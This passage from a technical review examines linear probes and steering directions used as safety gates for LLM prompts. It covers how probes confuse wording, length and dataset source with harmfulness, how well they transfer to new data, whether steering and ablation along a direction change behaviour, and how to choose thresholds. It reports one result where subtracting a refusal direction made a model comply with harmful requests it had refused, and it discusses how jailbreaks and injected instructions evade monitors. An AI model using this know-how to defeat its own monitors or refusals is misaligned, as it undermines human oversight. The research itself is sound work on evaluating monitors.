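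These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could in principle explain some of them, but not the worst cases. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained with the harmful dataset ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Sentence form is a likely reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and the harmless training set, Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions, so a harmful instruction looks more like the harmless class.

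In their first study, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply together how typical each word or short sequence of words is of each class. On the same in-distribution tests, these classifiers had accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, so high accuracy on these tests doesn't show that a probe detects more than vocabulary. Consistent with this, probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98.

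In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless ones but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove their typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

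This is good evidence that the score depends on phrasing, since the content was harmless both times. But some of the replacements produced odd text ("launder money" became "lauder clothes"), because GPT-4o had instructions to use words that looked or sounded similar. A probe may also score GPT-4o's style as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show how much of the recovery comes from that style.

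XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in the question about killing a Python process. In the third study, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But the four datasets also differ in wording, so the result doesn't show how the models would have judged the cleaned prompts.

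*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the input, then probes the activations that follow. This probe transfers better between datasets, largely regardless of which criterion the instruction names and even when its labels are meaningless. The paper does not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness.

### A text-only baseline

Several tests can help separate harm from its confounds. The easiest is to train a classifier on the text alone, which takes minutes and needs no access to the model. If this classifier separates the two classes as well as the score does, the test set can't show that the score measures anything beyond wording. This doesn't prove that the score measures wording, because two classifiers can give the same answers using different features.

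Noël cautions that the bag-of-words model had an easier task than the probe when it scored 0.993. It was trained on labelled prompts from the same set it was tested on, while the probe's direction was fitted on other prompts, without those labels. The 0.993 therefore measures how much the test set's wording reveals about the labels, and does not show that counting words works better than the probe.

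For a fair comparison, both classifiers must be trained on the same prompts and tested on the same unseen ones. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using XSTest. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?", built around the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, kept each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, and tested every classifier on a group left out of its training.

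Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes picked up something that word and character counts did not capture. The text-only classifier still did better than chance (0.5), which means the text contains some clues even though the set was designed to balance the vocabulary.

On a second test set from other sources, the probes' lead over the text-only classifiers shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. A lead on one test set therefore doesn't guarantee a similar lead on another. It also doesn't show that the probe detects harm, because the probe could be using topic, tone or sentence structure, which a bag-of-words model can't represent very well.

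### Length matching

Matching the prompts for length takes little more work. For each harmful prompt, the researcher picks a harmless one with about the same number of tokens, discards the rest and recalculates the AUROC. A large drop means the original figure depended on length.

The risk that the score reflects prompt length depends on the pooling rule. With maximum pooling, an extra token can raise an entry of the pooled vector but never lower it, so longer prompts tend to have larger entries even if nothing in them is harmful. If the direction was fitted on classes of different lengths, the score can reflect that difference. With last-token pooling, length affects the score less directly, but the model may still represent how long the text has been.

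Matching prompts by length removes only the difference in length between the classes. On Noël's evaluation-awareness set, length gave an AUROC of 0.595 and counts of individual words gave 0.993, so two classes of equal length would probably still be easy to separate by vocabulary. The conversations that Kale and Vishwanath studied would also need to be matched by position.

### Hard harmless prompts

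XSTest and similar benchmarks directly test whether alarming words trigger a gate. Running one takes little work because the prompts and labels already exist. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the 1,319 harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same kind. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, since OR-Bench relied on its own moderation to label prompts as safe.

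A low false positive rate on such prompts means little by itself, because a gate that never acts would have a rate of zero. The researcher also has to measure how many harmful prompts, preferably with the same vocabulary, the gate catches at the same threshold.

A hard set of harmless prompts can be easier to separate if the harmful prompts come from a source with a different format. For Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions, XSTest is easier to separate from harmful prompts than Alpaca is (with AdvBench as the harmful set, the mean AUROC is 0.998 for XSTest and 0.992 for Alpaca). XSTest consists largely of questions, while the harmful sources consist largely of instructions. This difference in sentence form may help to keep the XSTest scores low, even though the vocabulary of XSTest resembles that of harmful prompts.

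### Whole datasets held out

A random split puts prompts from every dataset into both the training set and the test set, so a probe can do well by recognising where a prompt comes from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, removed this advantage by training a logistic regression probe on activations from all datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The collection has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for this test. It covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), injected instructions, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text.

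| Model | AUROC with random splits | AUROC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. At the default threshold of 0.5, the rise in errors varied widely between datasets. On Enron, a collection of ordinary office emails, the FPR was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. On the largest set of password attacks, the FNR rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two rates for each dataset come from different samples, but sampling can hardly account for differences this large. On two other datasets, the error rate rose by less than three percentage points.

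The probe missed 57% of HarmBench when that dataset was held out, even though the training data included AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.4% on harmless datasets, it caught 46% of harmful requests, 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of password attacks.

A prompt's source dataset is easy to identify from the activations. A classifier trained on features derived from them picked the correct dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of prompts, and one trained on the raw activations did so for 89.1%. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the held-out test contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source often determines its label. Accuracy was also 12.5 points lower on five datasets with a more even mix of both classes when they were held out of training, so the drop is not limited to single-class datasets.

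Fomin does not claim that dataset shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Projecting out 16 directions that identify datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, but raised it by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Random projections of the same size had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data, closed the gap.

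Part of the gap may have causes other than shortcuts. A probe that had learned to detect harmful requests could still miss attempts to extract a password if its training data contained none, because the content would be new as well as the format. The pooled AUROC also combines scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset. If one probe's scores are higher overall than another's, the difference lowers the pooled AUROC even when each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. Such a shift is a problem for a fixed threshold, but it isn't evidence that a probe detects something other than harmfulness.

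The test can also be too lenient if a similar dataset remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and when Fomin held out both together, the probe caught 45% of their prompts, down from 71%. Success on one new dataset is also weak evidence of success on another, and results on the same dataset can vary by model. The probe caught 98.9% of the injected instructions in InjecAgent with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

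Some directions still work on sources they were not fitted on. Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca without final punctuation, separate HarmBench from Alpaca with a mean AUROC of 0.961 and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with 0.962. Full stops can't explain these results, and the difference between questions and instructions probably doesn't either, since both sides consist mostly of instructions. The prompts used for fitting were also mostly instructions on both sides, which may be why these directions transfer so much better than the probes Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions. Training data seems to matter at least as much as the decision to use a probe.

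### Paired prompts that differ in what they ask for

The most laborious test uses pairs of prompts, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one prompt might ask for help spreading a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The test is laborious because someone has to write or generate the pairs and check each one by hand.

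Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, reviewed 450 pairs and used them to test directions on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The method closely follows Llorente-Saguer's, again fitting the directions on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on new AdvBench prompts and the harmless half of XSTest, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

The directions still usually ranked the harmful prompt above its harmless partner, in 83% to 93% of pairs. The AUROC can be much lower than this because some topics score higher overall than others. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts about malware score 8 and 7, and those about fraud score 5 and 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but the AUROC also compares prompts across topics. The harmless malware prompt (7) outscores the harmful fraud prompt (5), so only three of the four comparisons are correct.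 Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful prompts also blocks the harmless malware prompt.

Schwarz's thresholds, set to catch about 95% of harmful prompts on the original data, caught 94% to 100% of the harmful prompts in the 70 pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same thresholds blocked few prompts on XSTest, a well-known test of hard harmless prompts, so a gate can pass that test and still block legitimate requests in a sensitive field. When new thresholds were chosen on the pairs themselves, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Other types of classifier, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

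The activations probably contain more of the distinction than these directions use. Classifiers that Schwarz trained directly on labelled pairs could distinguish the two kinds of request on all three models tested. But language models generated the candidate pairs and may have worded the legitimate requests in a recognisable way, so this result also needs a text-only baseline. Pairs also can't test for intentions that the text doesn't express. An attacker posing as an incident responder can send exactly the same prompt as a real responder, and no score computed from that prompt alone will separate them.

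Kale and Vishwanath applied the idea of pairs to the training data. They added the same conversations without the injected instruction, and harmless text formatted like an injection, both labelled as harmless. Across six models, in applications that the training data included, this lowered the probes' false alarm rate on conversations without an injection from 41–80% to 4–27%. For the harmless text that resembled an injection, the rate fell from at least 92% to at most 16%. When the threshold was set using normal traffic, the median share of successful attacks that the probe caught rose from 91% to 95%. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probe caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

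## Does a direction that separates prompts also change behaviour?

Some gates respond to a high score by steering the model, often along the same direction that produced the score. This assumes more than a high AUROC can show. Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test:

- The direction separates the classes. To test this, project new prompts onto it and compute the AUROC.
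- Pushing along the direction changes behaviour. To test this, add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and compare the answers with unsteered ones.
- The model itself uses the direction. To test this, project it out of the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

A gate that refuses or escalates prompts only needs a direction that separates the two classes. If a rule also steers the model along that direction, steering must change the model's behaviour as intended, although an operator can avoid this requirement by detecting with one direction and steering with another. Neither rule strictly needs the model itself to use the direction. Whether the model uses it matters more to someone who relies on the score as a long-term monitor, because later training could change the model's behaviour without changing an unused direction or its score.

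Changing the model's answers by adding a vector along the direction doesn't show that the model uses the direction either. A large enough vector can change the answers even if the model normally computes them from something else.

### Better separation tends to go with better steering

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares separation and steering on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. In each question, one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. Braun appended each answer in turn, recorded the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, and computed the mean difference between the two answers' activations over 250 questions. He then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions and measured how far the vector shifted its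 preference between the two answers.

The average shift was in the intended direction, but for about a third of all questions the shift was in the opposite direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Datasets with a higher d′ along the mean-difference direction had larger shifts and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The rank correlations of d′ with both measures and with an overall ranking of the datasets by steerability are statistically significant. d′ also correlates significantly with AUROC, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the overlap coefficient, so any of the four would probably have given similar results.

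One likely reason is that steering adds the same vector to every prompt. If the difference between the two answers points in a different direction for each question, the differences partly cancel when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, the difference for a single question was about twice as long as the average vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. Since the individual differences, projected onto the average vector, have a mean equal to that vector's length, these ratios correspond to a typical cosine of about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable, where a single vector describes few of the questions well.

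These results come from one layer of one model, and the two classes are different answers to the same question, not different kinds of prompt. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families after controlling for major confounders.

The measured separation depends on the direction used. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for how the activations vary within each class. In Braun's example of a dataset with poor steering, the classes overlapped along the mean-difference direction but not along the LDA direction. Across the 36 datasets, the d′ values for the two directions did not correlate significantly. Part of the LDA separation must come from overfitting, since Braun fitted the LDA direction and measured the separation on the same 1,000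 activations. An AUROC of 1 from a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that the mean difference will steer well.

### Why the best detector can steer badly

A good detector can use parts of the activations in which the two classes do not differ. Suppose the activations have two entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The average harmful prompt is 1 higher than the average harmless prompt in the first entry and the same in the second. Both entries also rise with the formality of the text, which is unrelated to harm, so their correlation is 0.9 within each class.

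The mean-difference direction, (1, 0), has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry from the first cancels most of the variation due to formality. The gap between the classes is still 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so d′ rises to 2.29 and the AUROC to 0.95.

Adding a vector of length 1 along the mean difference moves the average harmless prompt exactly onto the average harmful one. Adding the same length along the better detector, which is (0.74, −0.67) after scaling to length 1, raises the first entry by only 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. The two classes do not differ in the second entry, so lowering it is only a side effect. It also produces a combination of entries that is rare in real prompts, where the two usually rise and fall together.

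Sadeghi and Becker looked for this difference in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). For truthfulness and for sentiment, they built a series of directions that ran from a strongly corrected detector to the plain mean difference. A larger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text.

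The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The mean difference was not always the best choice for steering, however. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series had a 27% to 56% stronger effect, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for detection and steering.

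### A concept can be present without reaching the output

The effect on behaviour depends on the layer as well as the direction. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its last layer's vector by a fixed matrix. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer's vector to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures how well a layer is aligned with the output by the share of prompts for which this token is the correct answer.

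Billa compared this measure with steering on 24 simple concepts with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. In five models, the highest alignment at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. If the computation after the steered layer is roughly linear, adding a vector changes the output by whatever that vector contributes on its own. Adding the vector then makes a word more likely only if it points towards that word in the output.

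Billa therefore distinguishes three situations. If a layer does not yet represent the concept, no steering method can work there. If the layer represents the concept but the representation is not aligned with the output, adding the mean difference fails, although a more complex method might work. If the representation is aligned with the output, adding the mean difference usually works.

Classifier accuracy doesn't distinguish between the last two situations. On Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the probability of the target word by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. That layer was a much better choice for arithmetic, where steering raised the probability by 0.113, compared with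 0.130 at the best layer.

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 are inflated by the many concepts that had almost no alignment and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an alignment above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. Steering also failed for individual concepts, such as the distinction between odd and even numbers. That distinction had an alignment of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the probability of the target word by only 0.006, because the vector did not point towards the word "odd" in the output.

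Billa ran a smaller test that is closer to a safety gate. It used 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and steered the model towards answering instead of refusing. Layers with better separation tended to have a larger steering effect (a correlation of 0.945), so separation was a good guide to which layer to steer in this test. At the first three layers, the direction separated 65% to 88% of the prompts correctly, but steering along it had no effect or a slightly negative one. At layer 13, where the separation was perfect, subtracting the direction made the model comply with requests it had refused.

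### Detection and steering results side by side

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could both separate prompts and change behaviour. They studied deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each, they compared the mean difference, logistic regression and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

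They measured steering in two ways. In the first, the model reads a conversation without the behaviour and answers yes or no to whether the behaviour is present. A shift of 0 means steering did not change this answer, and a shift of 1 means it changed the answer as much as replacing the conversation with one that contains the behaviour. In the second, the steered model writes a reply, and another language model rates how strongly the reply shows the behaviour, from 1 to 10.

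The table shows results on test sets that differ from the training data. The steering strength is one unit, which is the distance between the two class averages along each direction.

| Behaviour | Direction | AUROC | Shift in yes/no answer | Rating of replies, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | Mean difference | 0.654 | 0.13 | 6.7 → 7.1 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.706 | −0.02 | 6.7 → 7.9 |
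| | Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.09 | 6.7 → 7.8 |
| High stakes | Mean difference | 0.737 | 0.72 | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.12 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| | Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.25 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | Mean difference | 0.802 | −0.92 | 1.0 → 9.4 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.02 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| | Attention probe | 0.861 | 0.54 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression has the highest AUROC and the smallest shift in the yes/no answer, while the mean difference has the lowest AUROC and the largest shift. For sycophancy, the attention probe has both the highest AUROC and the largest shift. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that this reversal comes partly from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies differ mostly in their last word, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the logistic regression and mean difference directions.

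The ratings of the replies mostly do not follow the yes/no answers. In the high-stakes test, the mean difference moved the yes/no answer 72% of the way, but the model's replies hardly changed. For sycophancy, the mean difference made the replies far more sycophantic while the yes/no answer moved the wrong way. The push also damaged the text, lowering its coherence rating from 8.2 to 4.2. At twice the strength, sycophancy returned to 1.0 and coherence fell to 1.0, the lowest possible rating.

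An operator who wants to steer a model's behaviour therefore has to test its replies, because changing how the model judges a conversation may not affect what it writes. The high-stakes direction did work on situations like those in its training data, where twice the strength raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5.

Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones. The steered vectors also differ from the ones that produced the AUROCs. For high stakes and sycophancy, detection used layers 20 and 19, while steering used directions fitted separately at layers 6 to 10. The table therefore compares methods of finding directions more than individual directions.

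A steering test also needs random directions as a control, because any large push can change the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes this control for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. On Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive push had an effect of 9.1 percentage points along the learned direction, −0.8 along a random direction and −0.3 along a perpendicular one.

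### Removing the direction

Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by projecting it out of the activations while the model runs and measuring the behaviour again. The formula is the same as in the earlier test of whether a new probe could still separate the classes, but the outcome measured here is the model's behaviour. This necessity check tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction.

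An independent developer proposed this check as a routine step for safety probes and tested it on refusal and sycophancy in models from four families. Directions with an AUROC of at least 0.91 also steered the model successfully, but removing them did not always reduce the behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing the mean-difference direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. In Llama-3, removing the mean-difference direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect.

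The developer attributes the Gemma-2 result to a confound, such as formality or length, that varies widely within each class and dominates the mean difference. Projecting out the mean difference would then remove mostly the confound and leave the cause of the behaviour in place. After the developer removed the main direction of variation within the classes and refitted the mean difference, projecting out the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

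The full procedure fits both the plain and corrected versions of the mean difference. It uses the plain version if their cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected version otherwise. It then removes the chosen direction at every token and accepts that direction only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. It found a working direction in 17 of 22 test cases and rejected the chosen direction in the other five.

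The developer counts all 22 decisions as correct, but chose the 0.80 cutoff using the same cases, which cover only two behaviours. A rejection doesn't prove that the information is unused, because later layers may rebuild what the projection removed, or several directions may encode it. An acceptance can also be misleading if removing the direction damages the model more generally. Removing an unrelated direction as a control would help rule this out.

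### AUROC as a screen

Steering and removal tests require the model to generate many answers and someone to judge them, while an AUROC needs only stored activations. Researchers may therefore use the AUROC to decide which directions to test further. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, set a rule for doing this in advance. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and objected to the answers. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction that separated these cases from those in which the model kept its answer.

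Aamir and Bin Adil required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used for fitting, and a clear lead over label-permuted controls, before they would run the removal test. The best layers reached 0.582 and 0.548, so the test was not run. The same method separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one at an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that it could find a strong direction. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the AUROC was 0.81 on the data used for fitting and 0.53 on held-out questions. The 0.81 would have met the 0.70 threshold, although the direction did little better than chance on held-out questions.

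*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) repeated the study on eight models and ran the removal test on three. One of the three had failed the screen and served as a control.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switches to a wrong answer, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
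| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

They conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects behaviour, but three models are a small sample for such a claim. In the table, two directions passed the screen but only one had an effect, and the difference between them (6.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Passing the screen is therefore not enough to accept a direction. The evidence for rejecting directions that fail is weaker, because the interval for the rejected direction includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

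Braun's 36 datasets provide the better argument for rejecting a direction that separates the classes poorly. When the classes overlap heavily along the mean difference, adding it to the activations tends to shift many prompts the wrong way. An operator with many candidate directions can reasonably drop those with an AUROC near 0.5 on new prompts and focus on the rest. This rejects each direction only at the layer tested, so another layer or pooling rule may still be worth trying.

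A strict cutoff could discard good steering vectors. In the example with two entries, a cutoff of 0.80 would reject the mean difference, which has an AUROC of 0.76, and keep the detector that steers less well. Ranking the remaining candidates by AUROC could also favour weaker steering vectors. For deception and high stakes, it would have led Bajwa and Poesio to choose logistic regression, which had the smallest effect on the model's yes/no answers.

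## How should the threshold be chosen?

Four rules for choosing a threshold are common. One minimises the expected loss from the gate's errors. The others maximise TPR − FPR (Youden's index), maximise F1, which combines precision and recall, or cap the FPR. Each of these three implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as some number of false alarms. When harmful prompts are rare, that number can differ between the rules by a factor of more than 200.

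### Minimum expected cost

Let π be the base rate, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per prompt is

expected cost = π × FNR × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

To find the best threshold, we can consider one score s at a time. Let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be the densities of the two classes at s, which describe how common the score is among harmful and among harmless prompts. In the traffic as a whole, harmful prompts with this score occur in proportion to π × p₊(s) and harmless ones in proportion to (1 − π) × p₋(s). If the gate lets them all through, the harmful ones cost C_FN each. If it acts on them all, the harmless ones cost C_FP each. Acting is cheaper when

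π × p₊(s) × C_FN > (1 − π) × p₋(s) × C_FP

and dividing both sides gives the rule

p₊(s) / p₋(s) > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FP/C_FN)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) states the same condition in terms of this slope.

Suppose both classes have normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the negatives have a mean of 0 and the positives a mean of 2.90, so the AUROC is 0.98. One prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 999/100, or 9.99. For these distributions, its logarithm is d′s − d′²/2, so the threshold is

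s = d′/2 + ln(9.99)/d′ = 1.45 + 0.79 = 2.24

The FPR is about 1.2% and the TPR about 0.74. Other costs give quite different gates for the same score and base rate:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.2% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 7.4% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 26% | 0.99 |

Each tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the threshold by 0.79 standard deviations, and a tenfold change in the base rate has almost the same effect. The last row could describe a gate that only escalates, meaning it sends prompts to a second check instead of refusing them. If escalating a harmless prompt is a hundredth as bad as refusing it, a miss that is as bad as 100 of those refusals is as bad as 10,000 escalations.

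If the score is already a well-calibrated probability that the prompt is harmful, the gate should act when it exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this rule for a doctor who treats a patient only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The formula doesn't include the base rate because the probability already accounts for it.

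Most probes are trained on sets with a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic, so their probabilities are too high for real traffic. If a probe is trained and calibrated on equal numbers of both classes, an output of q corresponds to a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q), so a ratio of 9.99 corresponds to an output of 0.91. With a threshold of 1% on that output, the gate would act on a large share of harmless prompts.

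In the nine-prompt example, a threshold of 0.75 gives two misses and no false alarms, 0.55 gives one of each, and 0.35 gives no misses and two false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the three thresholds are equally good. If a miss is even slightly worse, 0.35 is best, and if a false alarm is worse, 0.75 is best. These results assume the example's base rate of 4/9. At a base rate of 1%, with the same TPRs and FPRs, 0.35 is best only when a miss is more than 79 times as bad as a false alarm.

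An operator can apply the rule without knowing the densities by calculating the expected loss at every candidate threshold on a calibration set, using the base rate expected in real traffic, and choosing the threshold with the lowest loss. Kramár and colleagues similarly minimise a weighted sum of FPR and FNR on validation data. They give the largest weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, but the weights apply to rates, which do not include the base rate. If an operator weights the FPR ten times as heavily as the FNR and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack still counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

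### Youden's index

W. J. Youden proposed his index, TPR − FPR, for medical tests in 1950. The rule is to use the threshold where the index is highest. In the nine-prompt example, that threshold is 0.35. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so the choice is the same whether 44% or 1% of prompts are harmful.

Youden's index, TPR − FPR, treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable only when the classes are equally common, although Smits quotes Youden as writing that it does so without that condition. Maximising the index is the same as minimising FNR + FPR, and this sum is proportional to the expected cost only if π × C_FN = (1 − π) × C_FP. Maximising it therefore treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

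Smits illustrates this with a fictitious test on 120 people. Each of three thresholds gives the same TPR and FPR whether 25% or 75% of the people are ill. When misses and false alarms are given equal weight in advance, an index based on those weights selects the highest threshold if 25% are ill and the middle one if 75% are. Youden's index selects the middle threshold in both cases. This amounts to counting a miss as three false alarms in the first case and as a third of a false alarm in the second, though nobody chose those weights.

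Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that maximising the index implies that the best probability threshold is the base rate. A gate chosen this way acts on every prompt that is more likely to be harmful than the average prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the gate acts on a prompt with a 0.11% chance of being harmful.

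Youden's index implies a weight for a miss relative to a wrongful refusal. At that weight, refusing every request is exactly as bad as having no gate. An operator who would rather have no gate than refuse every request therefore gives a miss less weight, and should set a higher threshold than the index gives.

Smits still sees some use for the index. In screening for a rare disease, a positive result may lead only to a visit to the doctor, so it can be sensible to accept many false alarms to avoid misses. A first-stage gate that escalates prompts is similar. But this argument depends on costs, so an operator who can make it can also use the cost rule directly.

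### What the base rate does to precision

The TPR and FPR don't depend on the base rate, but precision does. Precision is the share of triggered prompts that are harmful, so it affects anyone who has to deal with those prompts. Suppose a gate has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, and 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. It triggers on 80 of the harmful prompts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 80/1,079, or 7.4%.

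In general,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

| Base rate | Precision at TPR 0.80 and FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

Test sets usually have base rates near the top of this table. For example, almost half of Llorente-Saguer's evaluation prompts are harmful. Precision measured on such a set is a very poor guide to precision in use, but anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can recalculate it for another base rate.

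Dividing the share of correct triggers by the share of false ones gives a shorter version of the formula:

correct triggers per false trigger = (π/(1 − π)) × (TPR/FPR)

For half of all triggers to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the TPR has to be 999 times the FPR. With a TPR of 0.80, the FPR can be at most 0.08%. Lowering the FPR would help much more than raising the TPR. At an FPR of 1%, raising the TPR from 0.80 to 1 would only raise precision from 7.4% to 9.1%.

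Low precision doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong. Only about 6% of triggers are correct at 2.24, the threshold that minimizes weighted errors, because one miss is treated as equal to 100 false alarms.

### Maximum F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, and it does not depend on true negatives. In the nine-prompt example, F1 reaches its maximum of 0.80 at 0.35, the threshold that also maximizes Youden's index. The last column of the table uses the same TPRs and FPRs but assumes that only 1% of prompts are harmful.

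| Threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | F1 on the nine prompts | F1 at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
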